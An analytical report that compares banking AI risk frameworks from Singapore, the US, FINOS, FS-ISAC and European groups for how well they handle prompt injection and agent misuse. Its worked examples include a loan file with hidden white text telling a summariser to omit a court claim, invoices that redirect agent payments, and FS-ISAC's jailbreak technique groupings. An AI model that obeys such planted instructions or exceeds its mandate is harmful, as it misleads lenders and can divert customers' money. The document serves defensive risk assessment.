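The bank should test during development, again just before launch, and periodically afterwards in an isolated copy of the system. ABS notes that a team other than the developers often does this work. That is good practice, since developers tend to test for failures they have already thought of. The harms suggested in Control 4.1 all concern what a model writes and don't include a manipulated business decision, although the list is open-ended.

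None of the 44 controls sets a pass mark. Control 4.4 suggests a robustness score without specifying an acceptable value, and Control 6.3 has each bank set its own standards for the tests a system must pass. The summarisation case study calls for "low thresholds" on toxicity but gives no figure, and the only number it prescribes is a model setting.

This is defensible, because a failure rate that is harmless in a translation tool could be ruinous in a lending tool, and a rate measured on easy attacks can't be compared with one measured on hard attacks. But ABS could have required each bank to write down its own threshold before testing began. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, from IMDA, the Singapore government agency for digital industries, includes setting thresholds in its first step, before testing. Without such a rule, a bank can look at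 its test results before deciding what counts as good enough.

### A loan file with hidden instructions

The summarisation case study allows a fairly exact check of how these controls would perform against an indirect prompt injection. Suppose a small company applies for a loan and uploads its accounts. The file contains a line, in white text on a white page, telling any AI system to leave out a pending court claim and describe the company's cash flow as stable. A loan officer, who can't see the line, asks the bank's summariser for one page on the application. The software extracts all the text in the file, including the white line, and the model follows the instruction.

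Because the summary supports a lending decision, the case study would class this use as high risk, and the bank should choose its guardrails accordingly. Suppose it applies all nine. The relevant controls then fall into four groups:

| Likely effect | Controls |
|---|---|
| Would probably catch the false claim about cash flow | An expert's check of every summary against the original file (7.1 and 7.2) |
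| Might catch the attack | Output verification (2.3), relevancy checking (2.4), tests with unexpected data (4.3), human review of a sample (7.1), user reports (8.1), links to the source (8.2) |
| Cover only the user's prompt, as written | Input screening (2.5), the set of hostile prompts (4.2), automatic generation of hostile prompts (4.5) |
| Would do little | Model settings (2.2), content filtering (2.6), disclaimers (9.2) |

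The input filters proposed in the case study do not catch the hidden line in the uploaded file. They screen inputs for toxic and discriminatory language and, where the risk justifies it, reject prompts unrelated to summarising. The loan officer's honest request for a summary passes both checks. Even if the bank also ran the toxicity screen on the file, the hidden line would get through because it contains nothing offensive.

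The handbook describes a summariser as taking in "various input files, as well as a text prompt providing instructions", which treats the files and the prompt as separate things. One could argue that the file is part of the prompt, since the model receives everything as one text, but a bank that followed the handbook's wording would screen the officer's prompt and not the applicant's file.

The model settings don't help much either. The case study recommends a temperature of 0, which minimises randomness in the choice of each word, so the model gives nearly the same answer every time. This makes a system easier to test, but a model that follows the hidden line once will then follow it almost every time. The recommended instructions to summarise accurately and cite sources are more useful. If the summary has to cite a source for "stable" cash flow, the officer may follow the citation to a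 blank part of the page and question the claim.

Relevancy checking is of limited use here because the attacker wrote the source. The statement that cash flow is stable closely matches the file because the hidden line is in the file. Omitting the court claim barely affects the score, since any one-page summary of a long document leaves most of it out. The case study's monitoring measures have the same limitation because they also rely on the similarity between summaries and source files.

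Output verification is more likely to work, provided the bank instructs the second model to compare each claim with the figures in the accounts. But the second model then has to process the same file, including the hidden line, and may follow the same instruction. If it does flag a problem, one suggested response is to generate the summary again from the same file.

Red teaming could expose the weakness before launch. In the case study, testers try to obtain an inaccurate summary, which is what this attacker wants, and test the system's "suggestibility", but they do so by varying the user's suggestions and the wording of prompts. A tester who planted an instruction in a sample loan file would probably find the problem quickly. Control 4.3, on unexpected data, allows for such a test but doesn't mention it, and testers may not consider a loan file unexpected data if it looks normal apart from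 one invisible line.

The remaining safeguard is human review. The case study recommends that an expert periodically check a sample of summaries. If the bank samples 5 per cent of them, a single poisoned file has a 95 per cent chance of escaping review. If ten applicants each submitted one, there would still be about a 60 per cent chance that the expert reviewed none of them.

For "very high-risk" uses, the bank should consider making someone check all the extracted data. The case study describes lending decisions only as high risk, so a bank could reasonably treat this stronger check as optional. If a bank does adopt it, a reviewer who compares the summary with the accounts should notice that cash flow isn't stable. The omitted court claim is harder to catch, because the reviewer's task is to confirm that what the tool extracted is true. Only someone who reads the whole file would notice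 the omission, and the bank bought the tool to avoid that reading.

The working group came close to identifying this problem. It pointed out that a summarisation system may produce offensive output when it draws on unfiltered sources, such as web pages that members of the public have contributed to. It therefore recognised that an outsider's text can spoil a summary, but it applied the idea only to offensive language.

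ABS could partly fix this with a short amendment that extends Control 2.5 from user prompts to every document the model processes and adds a tool built to detect injections. None of the 44 controls names such a tool. Guidance from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, describes its use of PromptGuard, a small model built to detect jailbreaks and prompt injections. GovTech also notes that the attacks are becoming more sophisticated, so a detector would miss some of them. A bank could stop hidden instructions by deleting any text that a human reader couldn't see, but an attacker could respond by putting the instruction in visible text deep in a long document.

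### The coding case study

ABS's other case study, on tools that write software, is stricter. People should review all AI-generated code before the bank uses it, and the bank should test and label the code. Where the risk justifies it, the bank should also scan the code automatically for known security flaws. Red teamers should try to make the tool produce code with such flaws. The working group considered code especially suitable for red teaming because a tester can run a program to see whether it works, while the quality of a summary is partly a matter of opinion.

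The difference in human review is understandable, because one faulty program in a bank's core systems could affect every customer. The review also gives coding tools more protection against attacks than a reader would expect from the handbook's list of risks. If a hidden instruction in an outside document caused the tool to write unsafe code, the scan or the human review could still catch that code. A summary that goes straight to a busy loan officer gets no equivalent checks.

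Most banks will license their coding tools from large cloud companies. The same tool may suggest a variable name or write part of a payment system, so the working group advised banks to govern the tool and its individual uses separately. Banks could apply some restrictions to everyone and others only to risky work.

The handbook acknowledges that a bank that buys a finished product generally has fewer options. It says such banks may use "different controls" but doesn't specify which.

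### The stated reasons for the limits

ABS acknowledged most of these gaps. It presented the handbook as a baseline drawn from its members' experience so far and stated that the list of risks was not "exhaustive, prescriptive, or used as the sole reference". Each bank must still assess its own systems and remains responsible for what it puts into use. ABS left out training data and the explanation of model decisions because banks currently have little control over either.

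It also promised future work on cybersecurity, data security, privacy and robustness, among other subjects. The guardrails would be added to Project Moonshot, a Singapore toolkit for testing LLMs.

These are fair reasons for a first edition, and a short text that banks use may do more good than a complete one they ignore. The weak point is the handover to other committees, because the handbook sets no date for it and includes no interim control for a bank that is deploying a summariser. It also doesn't mention that the attack to which one of its two worked examples is most exposed falls in the excluded area.

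Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* dates the handbook's publication to 24 March 2026, four days after MAS released the MindForge toolkit, although the handbook's cover still gives May 2025. The version that the Association of Banks in Singapore put online in March 2026 has the same scope, controls and case studies as the earlier text, with a few small corrections.

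According to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *AI & Data Management* page, the committee has since developed a companion guide on validation. The guide covers common use cases, their risks and ways to assess whether guardrails are effective and reliable, and it complements the guidelines that MAS issued in October 2026. It fills a gap in the handbook, which lists many controls but gives banks little help in judging whether they work. Better validation won't make up for a risk the handbook omits, though. A bank could show that its input filter blocks every hostile prompt an employee might type, and the loan applicant's white text would still reach the model.

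## What do the US and open-source banking frameworks require?

FINOS and FS-ISAC both name the attack that the Singapore handbook misses, an instruction hidden in a document that the model reads. Under the largest US text, the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, a firm first works out how much it depends on AI, which determines how many of the framework's 230 control objectives apply to it.

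### How the US framework works

According to Mushahwar and Rippe, the Treasury released the framework and a shared glossary on 19 February 2026. Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions* says the glossary is meant to get legal, technical and business staff using the same terms. Safety was one aim, but the Treasury also expected the two documents to support "quicker and more widespread adoption of AI".

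Illinois Lawyer Now (2026) lists four components. A questionnaire places the firm at one of four stages of AI adoption. A matrix lists risks and the control objectives that address them. A guidebook explains how to use the questionnaire and matrix, and a reference guide gives examples of controls and evidence for every objective.

The matrix keeps the structure of NIST's general AI framework, which has four functions: Govern (policies and responsibilities), Map (what a system does and what could go wrong), Measure (assessment) and Manage (acting on the results). Each function is divided into categories and sub-categories, and the Cyber Risk Institute added its own objectives under the sub-categories. For example, objective GV-1.1.1 is in the Govern function, under the policies and processes category and its legal compliance sub-category. To meet this objective, a firm identifies the laws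 and contracts that apply to its AI and builds them into its procedures.

KPMG counts 81 objectives under Govern, 47 under Map, 59 under Measure and 43 under Manage. The Govern objectives, more than a third of the total, concern how a firm organises itself. They can help a bank establish who is responsible for its chatbot, but they don't make the chatbot harder to fool.

Each objective comes with a risk statement, implementation guidance, the adoption stages it applies to, and one main principle from NIST's list, such as "secure and resilient" or "privacy-enhanced".

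### The adoption stage

The firm completes the questionnaire itself, comparing its practices with descriptions in six areas: business impact, governance, deployment model, use of outside AI suppliers, organisational goals, and the sensitivity of its data. The stage descriptions below come from KPMG, and the number of objectives at each stage comes from Schneider Downs' *Navigating the Cyber Risk Institute's Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*.

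| Stage | Typical firm | Objectives that apply | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | AI has no part in critical functions or business decisions | 21 | |
| Minimal | AI does non-critical tasks, doesn't face outsiders and doesn't handle sensitive data | 126 | 105 |
| Evolving | AI drives some outcomes but no critical business decisions | 193 | 67 |
| Embedded | AI makes autonomous decisions with sensitive data, in critical functions | 230 | 37 |

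The number of objectives increases most at the early stages. A firm that uses AI only for harmless internal tasks already has to meet more than half of them, so the requirements are substantial even for limited use.

The weakness is that the stage describes the whole firm, while an attacker targets one system. Suppose a small credit union's only AI tool summarises incoming email for employees. Customers never use the tool and nothing critical depends on it, so the credit union could easily place itself at the Minimal stage. But anyone can send the tool text by emailing the credit union, and none of the six areas specifically covers exposure to text from outsiders. A careful manager would still notice that members' emails contain sensitive data, which points to the Evolving stage and 67 more objectives, but a hurried one might notice only that the tool is internal.

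The loan summariser from the Singapore case raises a similar problem at a higher stage. In KPMG's chart, the Evolving stage includes "high-risk production applications" but excludes critical business decisions. A bank whose summariser informs lending decisions without making them could argue for either Evolving or Embedded.

Firms can defer the objectives meant for later stages, so a firm saves work by classifying itself at a lower stage. FTI Consulting's *Banking's AI Rulebook* finds no guidance in the framework on classifying a firm's maturity. This presumably refers to borderline cases, since the questionnaire describes each stage. The paper advises firms to lean towards the higher stage, because a firm that underestimates its maturity may miss essential controls. The advice is sensible, but FTI helps firms implement controls and so has a commercial interest in giving it.

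### From an objective to evidence

The reference guide offers five example controls and four examples of evidence for each objective, or 1,150 controls and 920 pieces of evidence in total. The Singapore handbook has 44 controls, but the figures aren't strictly comparable because the US examples are optional and many firms will need only some of them. KPMG also warns firms not to treat the examples as a guarantee of satisfying regulators.

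Some objectives are more specific than others. Govern 1.2.3 calls for the firm to develop a policy on acceptable uses of AI, which is close to a control because an auditor can ask to see the policy. Others describe a process and leave its content open. The table below takes three objectives on suppliers, privacy and monitoring from Illinois Lawyer Now's summary. The last column suggests records that would make each objective relevant to prompt injection. These are illustrations and don't come from the reference guide.

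| Objective | What the firm does | A record that would cover prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 6.1.1 | Evaluates outside AI products on criteria that include security, privacy and contract terms | The supplier's dated results from tests with hidden instructions in documents |
| Measure 2.10.1 | Examines and documents a system's privacy risks, and prepares for incidents such as data breaches | A list of the customer records that a hijacked model could reach |
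| Manage 3.1.5 | Monitors the AI risks of outside suppliers, including whether they keep to their contracts | A log of model changes, with a repeat of the attack tests after each one |

A bank could meet all three without considering prompt injection. Under Govern 6.1.1, for example, it could ask a supplier about encryption and passwords, and the filed answers would be good evidence of a security review even if the supplier's product follows instructions hidden in white text in a loan file.

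None of the ten objectives that Illinois Lawyer Now summarises directly concerns hostile input. It chose them because lawyers can help with them, so they may not be representative of the other 220. An objective on hostile input would most naturally fall under NIST's Measure 2.7, which covers evaluating a system's security and resilience. The framework's references include NIST's profile for generative AI, which describes direct and indirect prompt injection.

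A bank can sort the matrix by principle, and its security team might start with the objectives under "secure and resilient". That group probably leaves out some relevant objectives, because each objective has only one main principle. An attack that leaks customer data is also a privacy problem, and one that distorts a loan summary makes the system less "valid and reliable".

KPMG acknowledges that the Cyber Risk Institute's framework isn't an exhaustive catalogue of risks or controls and doesn't give instructions for particular roles. The institute's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board, warns that advanced models make it much easier for malicious actors to get started. It lists this under "timeline compression", meaning that firms have less time to fix a weakness.

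### The FINOS catalogue

Version 3 of FINOS's *AI Governance Framework* (2026), dated 26 October 2026, is a public web page that lists numbered operational, security and regulatory risks, together with controls, called mitigations. For each system, a bank uses a short method to identify the relevant risks, then looks up the mitigations for them. The assessment doesn't depend on the bank's overall stage of adoption, so the credit union's email summariser would get its own.

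A typical entry has a summary, an explanation of the mechanism, examples from finance, and links to research and outside lists. FINOS also maps the framework to the EU's AI Act, the international standard ISO 42001, and texts from NIST and OWASP. These mappings save work for a bank that answers to several authorities, since one control may count towards several requirements, but they aren't evidence that the control works.

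### The prompt-injection entry

The catalogue lists prompt injection as RI-10. FINOS notes that both outsiders and malicious employees can carry out the attack, usually without special privileges, because they only need a way to get text to the model. LLMs don't firmly separate instructions from data, so the possible damage is broader and harder to predict than with older programming languages. It includes wrong answers, offensive content, leaked data and exhausted computing resources.

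The entry's example of a direct attack is a user who tells a support chatbot to drop its instructions, pose as a hacker and reveal an administrator's password. One example of an indirect attack, very similar to the loan file, is a user uploading a document that contains hidden instructions for the assistant to ignore safety rules and expose customer data. Another is a web page with a script that inserts instructions into a browser assistant's context.

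FINOS gives financial examples of both kinds of attack. A direct attack could make an advisory chatbot disclose the firm's investment algorithms, invent a transaction history or skip the check that a product suits the customer. An indirect attack could alter the summary an analyst receives, send the processed data to an outsider or execute commands in a connected system. RI-10 gives a red team considerably more to look for than the Singapore handbook, whose list of harms mostly concerns offensive or inaccurate text.

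RI-10 also covers reconnaissance, in which an attacker uses injected prompts to extract the system's instructions, reference documents and weak points. The attacker can then use that knowledge to plan another attack or copy the system. A leak of a bank chatbot's notes on tone of voice matters because it shows the attacker which instructions to work around, even if the notes themselves are harmless.

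The only public incident in RI-10 involves the delivery company DPD, whose chatbot gave offensive and sarcastic replies when a customer prompted it in unexpected ways. FINOS also cites this incident under RI-05, which covers changes to the underlying model. Both classifications could be right, because an update can weaken a safeguard that a user then gets past. The incident embarrassed DPD, but it is weak evidence for the entry's more serious financial scenarios, which are hypothetical.

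### What FINOS concedes

RI-10 doesn't promise that any measure will stop prompt injection. Its comments on instructions and data imply but don't state that a filter can't reliably tell them apart. RI-04, the FINOS entry on hallucination, states directly that a bank has no reliable way to ensure that a model's answer uses only the facts in its prompt. So even if the bank removes every hidden instruction from the loan file, the summary may still contain a claim that the accounts don't support.

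A further concession, in RI-06, affects testing. Models can give different outputs for the same input, and FINOS warns that intermittent faults may escape diagnosis. Suppose a hidden instruction works one time in ten. A tester who tries it once has a 90 per cent chance of seeing it fail. Even after 20 independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is still about 12 per cent:

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

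One blocked attack is therefore poor evidence that a defence works. The bank can reduce this variation through the model's settings, as the Singapore case study recommends. But an attacker can try different wordings, and FINOS adds that slightly rephrasing a prompt, or changing its position in the text, can also change the result.

### Other entries on retrieved documents

Prompt injection appears in RI-14 as well as RI-10. RI-14 covers systems that drift from their business purpose, and it includes malicious content in a firm's knowledge base that manipulates the model's answers. FINOS puts RI-14 in the operational group and RI-10 in the security group. A bank that divides the catalogue between departments should make one of them responsible for prompt injection, or it may repeat the gap between data and security teams in the Singapore handbook.

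RI-02 deals with the vector store, the database in which a firm keeps its documents as lists of numbers so that software can find relevant passages. An attacker who gains access can insert misleading entries that are hard to spot because people can't read the numbers. Researchers have also recovered much of the original text from such numbers, so storing documents this way doesn't keep them secret. FINOS identifies loose access permissions, missing encryption and poor audit logs as the main weaknesses.

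These are common database problems with standard solutions. A bank that limits who can add documents and records each addition can more easily trace a planted file. Access limits help much less with a loan application, because the bank has invited the applicant to upload it.

### From version 1 to version 3

The first drafts were mostly about chatbots and systems that retrieve documents, but six entries, RI-24 to RI-29, now concern AI agents. They come last in the numbering, which suggests that the maintainers added them after the core list. FINOS introduces RI-24 by contrasting agents with "traditional RAG-based implementations", which only retrieve documents and answer questions. Version 3 is also up to date with OWASP, since RI-24 links to the 2026 list's entry on excessive agency and RI-25 links to its entry on prompt injection. The first public text, from 2025, could not have cited either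 entry.

RI-24 covers agents that exceed their authority. An agent built to check balances might discover the bank's payment interface and use it, or combine several permitted steps to do something the bank would not have allowed as a single action. This can happen without an attacker if the agent misinterprets a customer's request.

RI-25 extends prompt injection from what a model writes to which tools it selects, in what order, and with what details. An attacker might change only the beneficiary's account number, without changing which payment tool the agent uses. Screening the agent's written answer would not catch this, because the answer could look normal.

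RI-26 concerns outside servers that supply agents with tools and data through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. A malicious server can mislead every agent that relies on it. RI-28 describes how one compromised agent can affect others. In one scenario, a document-processing agent passes manipulated information to an agent that approves loans. If the loan applicant's white text fooled the summariser in such a system, there might be no loan officer to question the summary.

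Each agent entry ends with a list of weaknesses that make the risk worse, and most of these suggest a control. The right-hand column below gives one possible control for each. The wording of these examples is not FINOS's.

| Entry | Weakness | A control that would address it |
|---|---|---|
| RI-24 | Access rights don't depend on the type of agent | The balance-checking agent has no credentials for the payment system |
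| RI-24 | Permissions grow without review | Someone reviews each agent's permissions every quarter and removes unused ones |
| RI-25 | No check that the tool suits the task | Software rejects any payment request made during a balance enquiry |
| RI-25 | Weak checks on the details passed to a tool | Software compares the account number with the payee's approved record |
| RI-28 | Agents don't properly authenticate each other | The loan agent accepts data only from agents that prove their identity |

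The first four would still work if the attacker completely controlled the model's output, because ordinary software enforces them. The control for RI-28 is weaker than it looks, because a summariser that has followed hidden instructions is still the genuine summariser, so it would pass the identity check and deliver a false summary.

### FS-ISAC's early paper

FS-ISAC published *Adversarial AI Frameworks* in February 2024, two years before the US framework. Its working group wanted financial firms to have a common vocabulary for threats, so most of the paper is a taxonomy, followed by a summary that lists threats alongside controls. The paper covers direct and indirect prompt injection in separate sections.

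The loan file closely fits the paper's definition of an indirect injection, a malicious prompt in third-party data that the model retrieves. FS-ISAC also names several variants:

- In a stored injection, the attacker compromises the model's own database and leaves the prompt there for later retrieval.
- A recursive injection makes one LLM produce output that contains an instruction for another.
- An SQL injection via a prompt exploits systems that translate plain-language questions into database commands.
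- Remote code execution via a prompt gets the system to run code that the attacker has included in the text.

The recursive variant covers part of what FINOS later included in RI-28, although few banks had connected several agents in early 2024. Parameterised queries don't stop the SQL variant, because the model itself writes the command from the user's words.

For direct attacks, FS-ISAC groups techniques by the weakness they exploit:

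| Weakness | How the attack works | Typical forms |
|---|---|---|
| Competing objectives | Adds instructions that conflict with the model's original ones | Role-play, a set opening for the answer, a ban on refusals |
| Apparent authority | Persuades the model that the user has special rights | A claim to outrank the moderation rules |
| Mismatched generalisation | Puts the request in a form unlike the model's usual training data | Ciphers, Morse code, misspellings, another language |
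| Access to the model's internals | Calculates a string of text that makes the model comply | Computed prefixes and suffixes |

This grouping is more useful to a tester than a list of known prompts, because the table makes it easy to see which kinds of attack a bank has missed. A bank that has blocked a hundred role-play prompts, for example, may have done nothing about ciphers. FS-ISAC considers defences against specific prompt injections unlikely to be effective, because attackers can easily switch to something else. It gives less attention to attacks that need access to a model's internals. That is reasonable for banks that rent closed models, but banks that run open models on their own computers have more reason to worry about such attacks.

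The paper illustrates layered defence with BlackMamba, demonstration malware from the security company HYAS Labs. BlackMamba uses an LLM to rewrite part of its own code as it runs, which helps it avoid detection. It needs a way into the firm, a connection to an outside LLM and a channel for sending stolen data out. FS-ISAC proposes measures at each point, such as an email gateway, a block on unapproved LLM services and authentication for the messaging channel, along with an input filter and human review of outputs.

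The same reasoning applies to prompt injection, although BlackMamba isn't an example of it, since the attacker uses a model rather than tricking the bank's. A bank that can't stop its summariser from following a hidden instruction can still cut the connection the summariser would use to send out customer data. That wouldn't help the loan officer, because a distorted summary causes harm inside the bank.

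FS-ISAC does not recommend how much risk a firm should accept after applying the controls, because that depends on the firm and the use. The paper is a fixed document from early 2024, while FINOS can revise individual entries in its public catalogue when new attacks appear.

### Using the texts together

A bank can combine the three documents. KPMG notes that firms may adapt the US framework's risk statements, so a bank could add RI-10 to its matrix as a risk, assign it to a named manager and attach evidence. FS-ISAC's groups of techniques could help the red team vary its attacks, with each one planted in a sample loan file instead of typed as a prompt. This would cover the white text better than any of the documents alone, but someone at the bank has to recognise the problem first.

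The table compares how the three documents deal with one requirement, that a system should resist instructions hidden in the content it retrieves.

| Document | Does it name the attack? | Does it specify a control? | Does it specify a test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US framework (February 2026) | Not in the ten objectives that Illinois Lawyer Now summarises | Five optional example controls for every objective, whatever its subject | Four optional examples of evidence for every objective |
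| FINOS, version 3 (October 2026) | Yes, in RI-10, RI-14 and RI-25 | Not in the text of RI-10, as the catalogue lists mitigations separately | Not in the text of RI-10 |
| FS-ISAC (February 2024) | Yes, in a section of its own | Has a general summary of threats and controls | Sets no acceptable level of remaining risk |

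## What is required of AI agents that act for a bank or insurer?

Industry documents from 2026 tell banks and insurers to check what an AI agent is about to do, as well as what it reads and writes. If a summariser follows a hidden instruction, a loan officer may still question the misleading summary, but an agent with a payment tool could send money before anyone reads its output. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, counts among the chief security problems with agents consequential actions that the deployer never intended, whether they result from a prompt injection or an accumulation of errors.

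Limits on what an agent can do are also easier to enforce than filters on text. An attacker can phrase a hidden instruction in many ways, but stealing money requires a payment request with an amount and an account number, which ordinary software can check.

### The European proposals

The European Financial Services Round Table's *Security Risks in Agentic AI for Finance* (2026) has the fullest list of such limits. Security specialists from large European banks and insurers wrote it after a series of workshops. They identified six risks, including indirect prompt injection and agents that use tools beyond their intended scope, and gave each a control objective, example controls and a worked case.

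In one case, an attacker manipulates a customer-service agent into using its refund tool to send a large sum to an outside account. The paper proposes a policy engine, a program that applies fixed rules, to block any refund that changes the beneficiary's account number or exceeds an approved amount. It warns firms not to rely on an LLM's reasoning alone for this check.

In another, an invoice contains hidden instructions to delete the audit logs after processing. The bank's software strips out hidden text and anything that resembles an instruction before the agent reads the invoice. If something gets through, a validator rejects any plan that includes deleting logs and sends the case to a person. The Singapore banks' handbook lacked this kind of document screening for the loan file. The validator matters more than the stripping, which will miss some cleverly worded instructions.

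The European Financial Services Round Table also wants firms to list and ban the possible ways around each control. For example, an agent shouldn't be able to change its own permissions, the rules or the logs. The paper is a non-binding proposal, and the association was still seeking its members' views on it.

### What MindForge asks for

Singapore's Project MindForge covers agents as part of a much broader toolkit. *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions* (Yeo, 2026) lists the toolkit's three documents: a 26-page handbook for executives, the 173-page *Operationalisation Handbook* and 23 pages of case studies. The executive handbook sets out 17 "considerations", which Linklaters lists, and the *Operationalisation Handbook* gives detailed guidance on applying the associated practices.

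The considerations fall into four groups. The last column of this table applies each group to a payments agent, using examples that are not MindForge's.

| Group | Number | What the firm does | Example for a payments agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | 2 | Makes the board and senior managers accountable, and writes policies | A named executive answers for the agent's payments |
| Risk management | 4 | Adds AI to its existing risk framework, manages suppliers, rates each use and keeps an inventory | The inventory lists every tool the agent can use |
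| Life cycle | 9 | Controls each use from design to retirement | The bank repeats its injection tests when the agent gets a new tool |
| Support | 2 | Trains staff and supports deployment | Reviewers practise on invoices that contain hidden text |

More than half of the considerations concern the system's life cycle. Before launch, a firm assesses the system's purpose, design and data, along with any outside products in it. It builds in guardrails and ways to measure how well they work, tests and reviews the result, and prepares monitoring and contingency plans. After launch, it monitors the system and records changes so that the right people can review them.

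Of these steps, contingency planning and change management matter more for agents than for chatbots. A contingency plan for a chatbot may only need to specify who switches the chatbot off, but one for a payments agent must also cover payments already in progress. Change management matters because giving an agent a new tool increases the damage a prompt injection can do, even if the model and its instructions stay the same.

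The 17 considerations in Linklaters' list are too general to ensure protection against attack. None is specifically about security or hostile input, so a firm has to deal with prompt injection under headings such as guardrails, testing and suppliers. A bank could satisfy "appropriate guardrails" with a filter for offensive language, which would not stop a fraudulent payment.

The case studies come from DBS, the private bank Julius Baer, the insurer Prudential and an unnamed investment firm. DBS rates each use of AI by its materiality, tracks all its models in a central repository and extends accountability to the board. Its example is CodeBuddy, an in-house coding assistant that the bank introduced in phases, with human oversight and strict controls on data. Phased deployment limits how many people a fault can affect. But experience with a supervised coding assistant is weak evidence about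 an agent that moves customers' money.

### A checkpoint before each action

MAS and eight companies published a more specific design on 3 July 2026, in a white paper called *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). "Runtime" means when a system is operating, rather than being built or tested. PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* names the companies as Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorganChase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa.

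Banks validate a model before they deploy it and audit its actions afterwards, but they often have no check on an action when the agent proposes it. SAFR addresses this gap. Boksic (2026) reports in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* that the white paper also criticises how agents currently refer problems to people, because an email alert or a dashboard flag has no deadline and leaves no audit record. Boksic writes for a company that sells software for monitoring traffic between programs, and argues that SAFR depends on such monitoring.

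The proposed remedy is a checkpoint between the agent and the systems it acts on. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes the checkpoint's four components: an agent identity check, a repository of controls, a "disposition engine" that determines what happens to each proposed action, and an audit log.

Fintech News Singapore reports that a firm can install the checkpoint in two ways. In native integration, the agent produces a record for the checkpoint before each action. The alternative is a gateway, which is separate software that intercepts the requests an existing agent sends to other systems. The gateway looks safer against injection because it doesn't rely on the agent to produce the record. With either method, the payment system should refuse any request that hasn't passed the checkpoint, or a hijacked agent could bypass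 it.

SAFR is voluntary. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) points out that it is not regulatory guidance or a supervisory expectation, and doesn't anticipate either. MAS's final guidelines on AI risk do cover agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

### One payment through the checkpoint

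Suppose a furniture maker lets its bank's agent pay suppliers. The company's mandate, meaning the authority it has delegated, allows payments only to accounts on an approved list, up to S$20,000 each and S$60,000 a day. These limits are invented, because SAFR leaves them to each institution. A timber merchant on the list emails an invoice for S$8,400.

1. The agent reads the invoice and proposes a payment. It fills in a "governance envelope", a structured record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. The envelope gives the type of action and its details, here S$8,400 to the merchant's account. It also includes a trace of the agent's work, such as opening the invoice and finding the matching purchase order.
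2. The checkpoint verifies the agent's identity against a registry. This comes before every other check, so an unregistered agent gets no further.
3. The checkpoint retrieves the rules that apply. They can come from the bank's policies, regulation, the terms of the product and the company's mandate. Some are fixed tests, such as whether the amount is below S$20,000. Others concern the AI itself, such as whether the evidence is good enough, and these often give only a probability.
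4. The disposition engine compares the proposal with the rules and chooses an outcome. Boksic lists five factors that affect how strict it should be: whether the action is reversible, how much money is involved, how badly it could affect the customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and whether it is unusual. This payment is small and routine, so the engine approves it.
5. The audit log stores the envelope, the mandate, the rules applied, the outcome and the reasons for it, along with the time each stage took. The log is append-only, so new entries can't replace old ones, and any tampering should be evident.
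6. The payment system sends the money.

The engine has four possible outcomes. Each bank assigns actions to them according to its own rules, so the examples show one reasonable choice.

| Outcome | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-execute | The action goes ahead | S$8,400 to the timber merchant |
| Observe | The action goes ahead, with a flag for monitoring | A third invoice from the merchant in one week |
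| Escalate | The action waits for a person's approval | S$24,000 to the merchant |
| Deny | The checkpoint blocks the action | Any payment to an account that isn't on the list |

An action that exceeds the agent's mandate should be denied or held for approval. "Observe", which flags an action without stopping it, is a poor choice for payments that a bank can't reverse, because the flag may only help explain the loss afterwards.

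Suppose a thief sends a copy of the invoice with a line of white text saying that the merchant has changed banks and that S$48,000 is due today to a new account. The agent accepts this as true and proposes the payment. The checkpoint applies a fixed rule and denies the payment because the new account isn't on the list, even if the agent's envelope contains a convincing explanation. David C recommended this kind of limit, which doesn't depend on the model.

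If the bank's rules instead sent the payment to a reviewer, the protection would be weaker, because the reviewer would read the agent's explanation, which the thief partly wrote. A careful bank would show the reviewer the merchant's approved account details next to the proposed ones and have the reviewer phone the merchant on a known number.

### Harm that stays within the mandate

A mandate check compares an action with what the customer has allowed, but doesn't establish whether the customer would want that particular action. The table applies the furniture maker's mandate to several injected instructions, plus one from a compliance agent with its own mandate.

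| What the injection makes the agent do | Would a mandate check stop it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pay an account that isn't on the list | Yes | Software compares the account numbers |
| Pay S$48,000 to an approved supplier | Yes, or it would wait for approval | The amount exceeds the limit |
| Delete the record of a payment | Yes, if the agent has no permission to delete records | The action is outside its authority |
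| Pay an approved supplier S$19,500 for goods that never arrived | Probably not | The payee and the amount are both allowed |
| Leave an honest supplier's invoice unpaid | No | The agent proposes nothing, so there is nothing to check |
| Describe a risky client as low-risk in a compliance review | Probably not | Writing the review is the agent's job |

If an agent can pay only suppliers on an approved list, most thieves can't get paid for goods they never delivered. A dishonest supplier on the list still can, and so can a thief who gets into an honest supplier's email and bank account. Attackers can also target the list itself. If the agent can update suppliers' details from an incoming letter, an attacker can add an account one day and have the agent pay it the next, with each step apparently in order. The agent that makes payments should therefore not be able to edit the list.

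The limits still cap the loss:

maximum loss = daily limit × days until someone notices

The company can lose at most S$300,000 if it checks its accounts every five working days, or S$1.2 million if it checks every 20. A lower daily limit or more frequent checks would reduce the maximum loss without making the model harder to fool. Without a daily limit, an attacker could get around the limit on single payments by splitting a large sum into smaller ones.

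This problem is harder for insurers to contain, because a claims agent often pays people the insurer has never paid before. Suppose an agent may settle claims up to S$2,000, and a claimant submits a repair estimate with a hidden instruction to accept S$1,900 of invented damage. A list of approved payees would be of little use. The insurer would have to rely on evidence from someone other than the claimant, such as a trusted garage, or have a person check a random sample of small claims.

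Omissions are difficult for SAFR's design as a whole because its checkpoint examines actions. An attacker may benefit when an agent does nothing, for example when a fraud-monitoring agent fails to raise an alert. A separate program would have to look for the missing action, perhaps by listing every overdue invoice with no payment or recorded reason.

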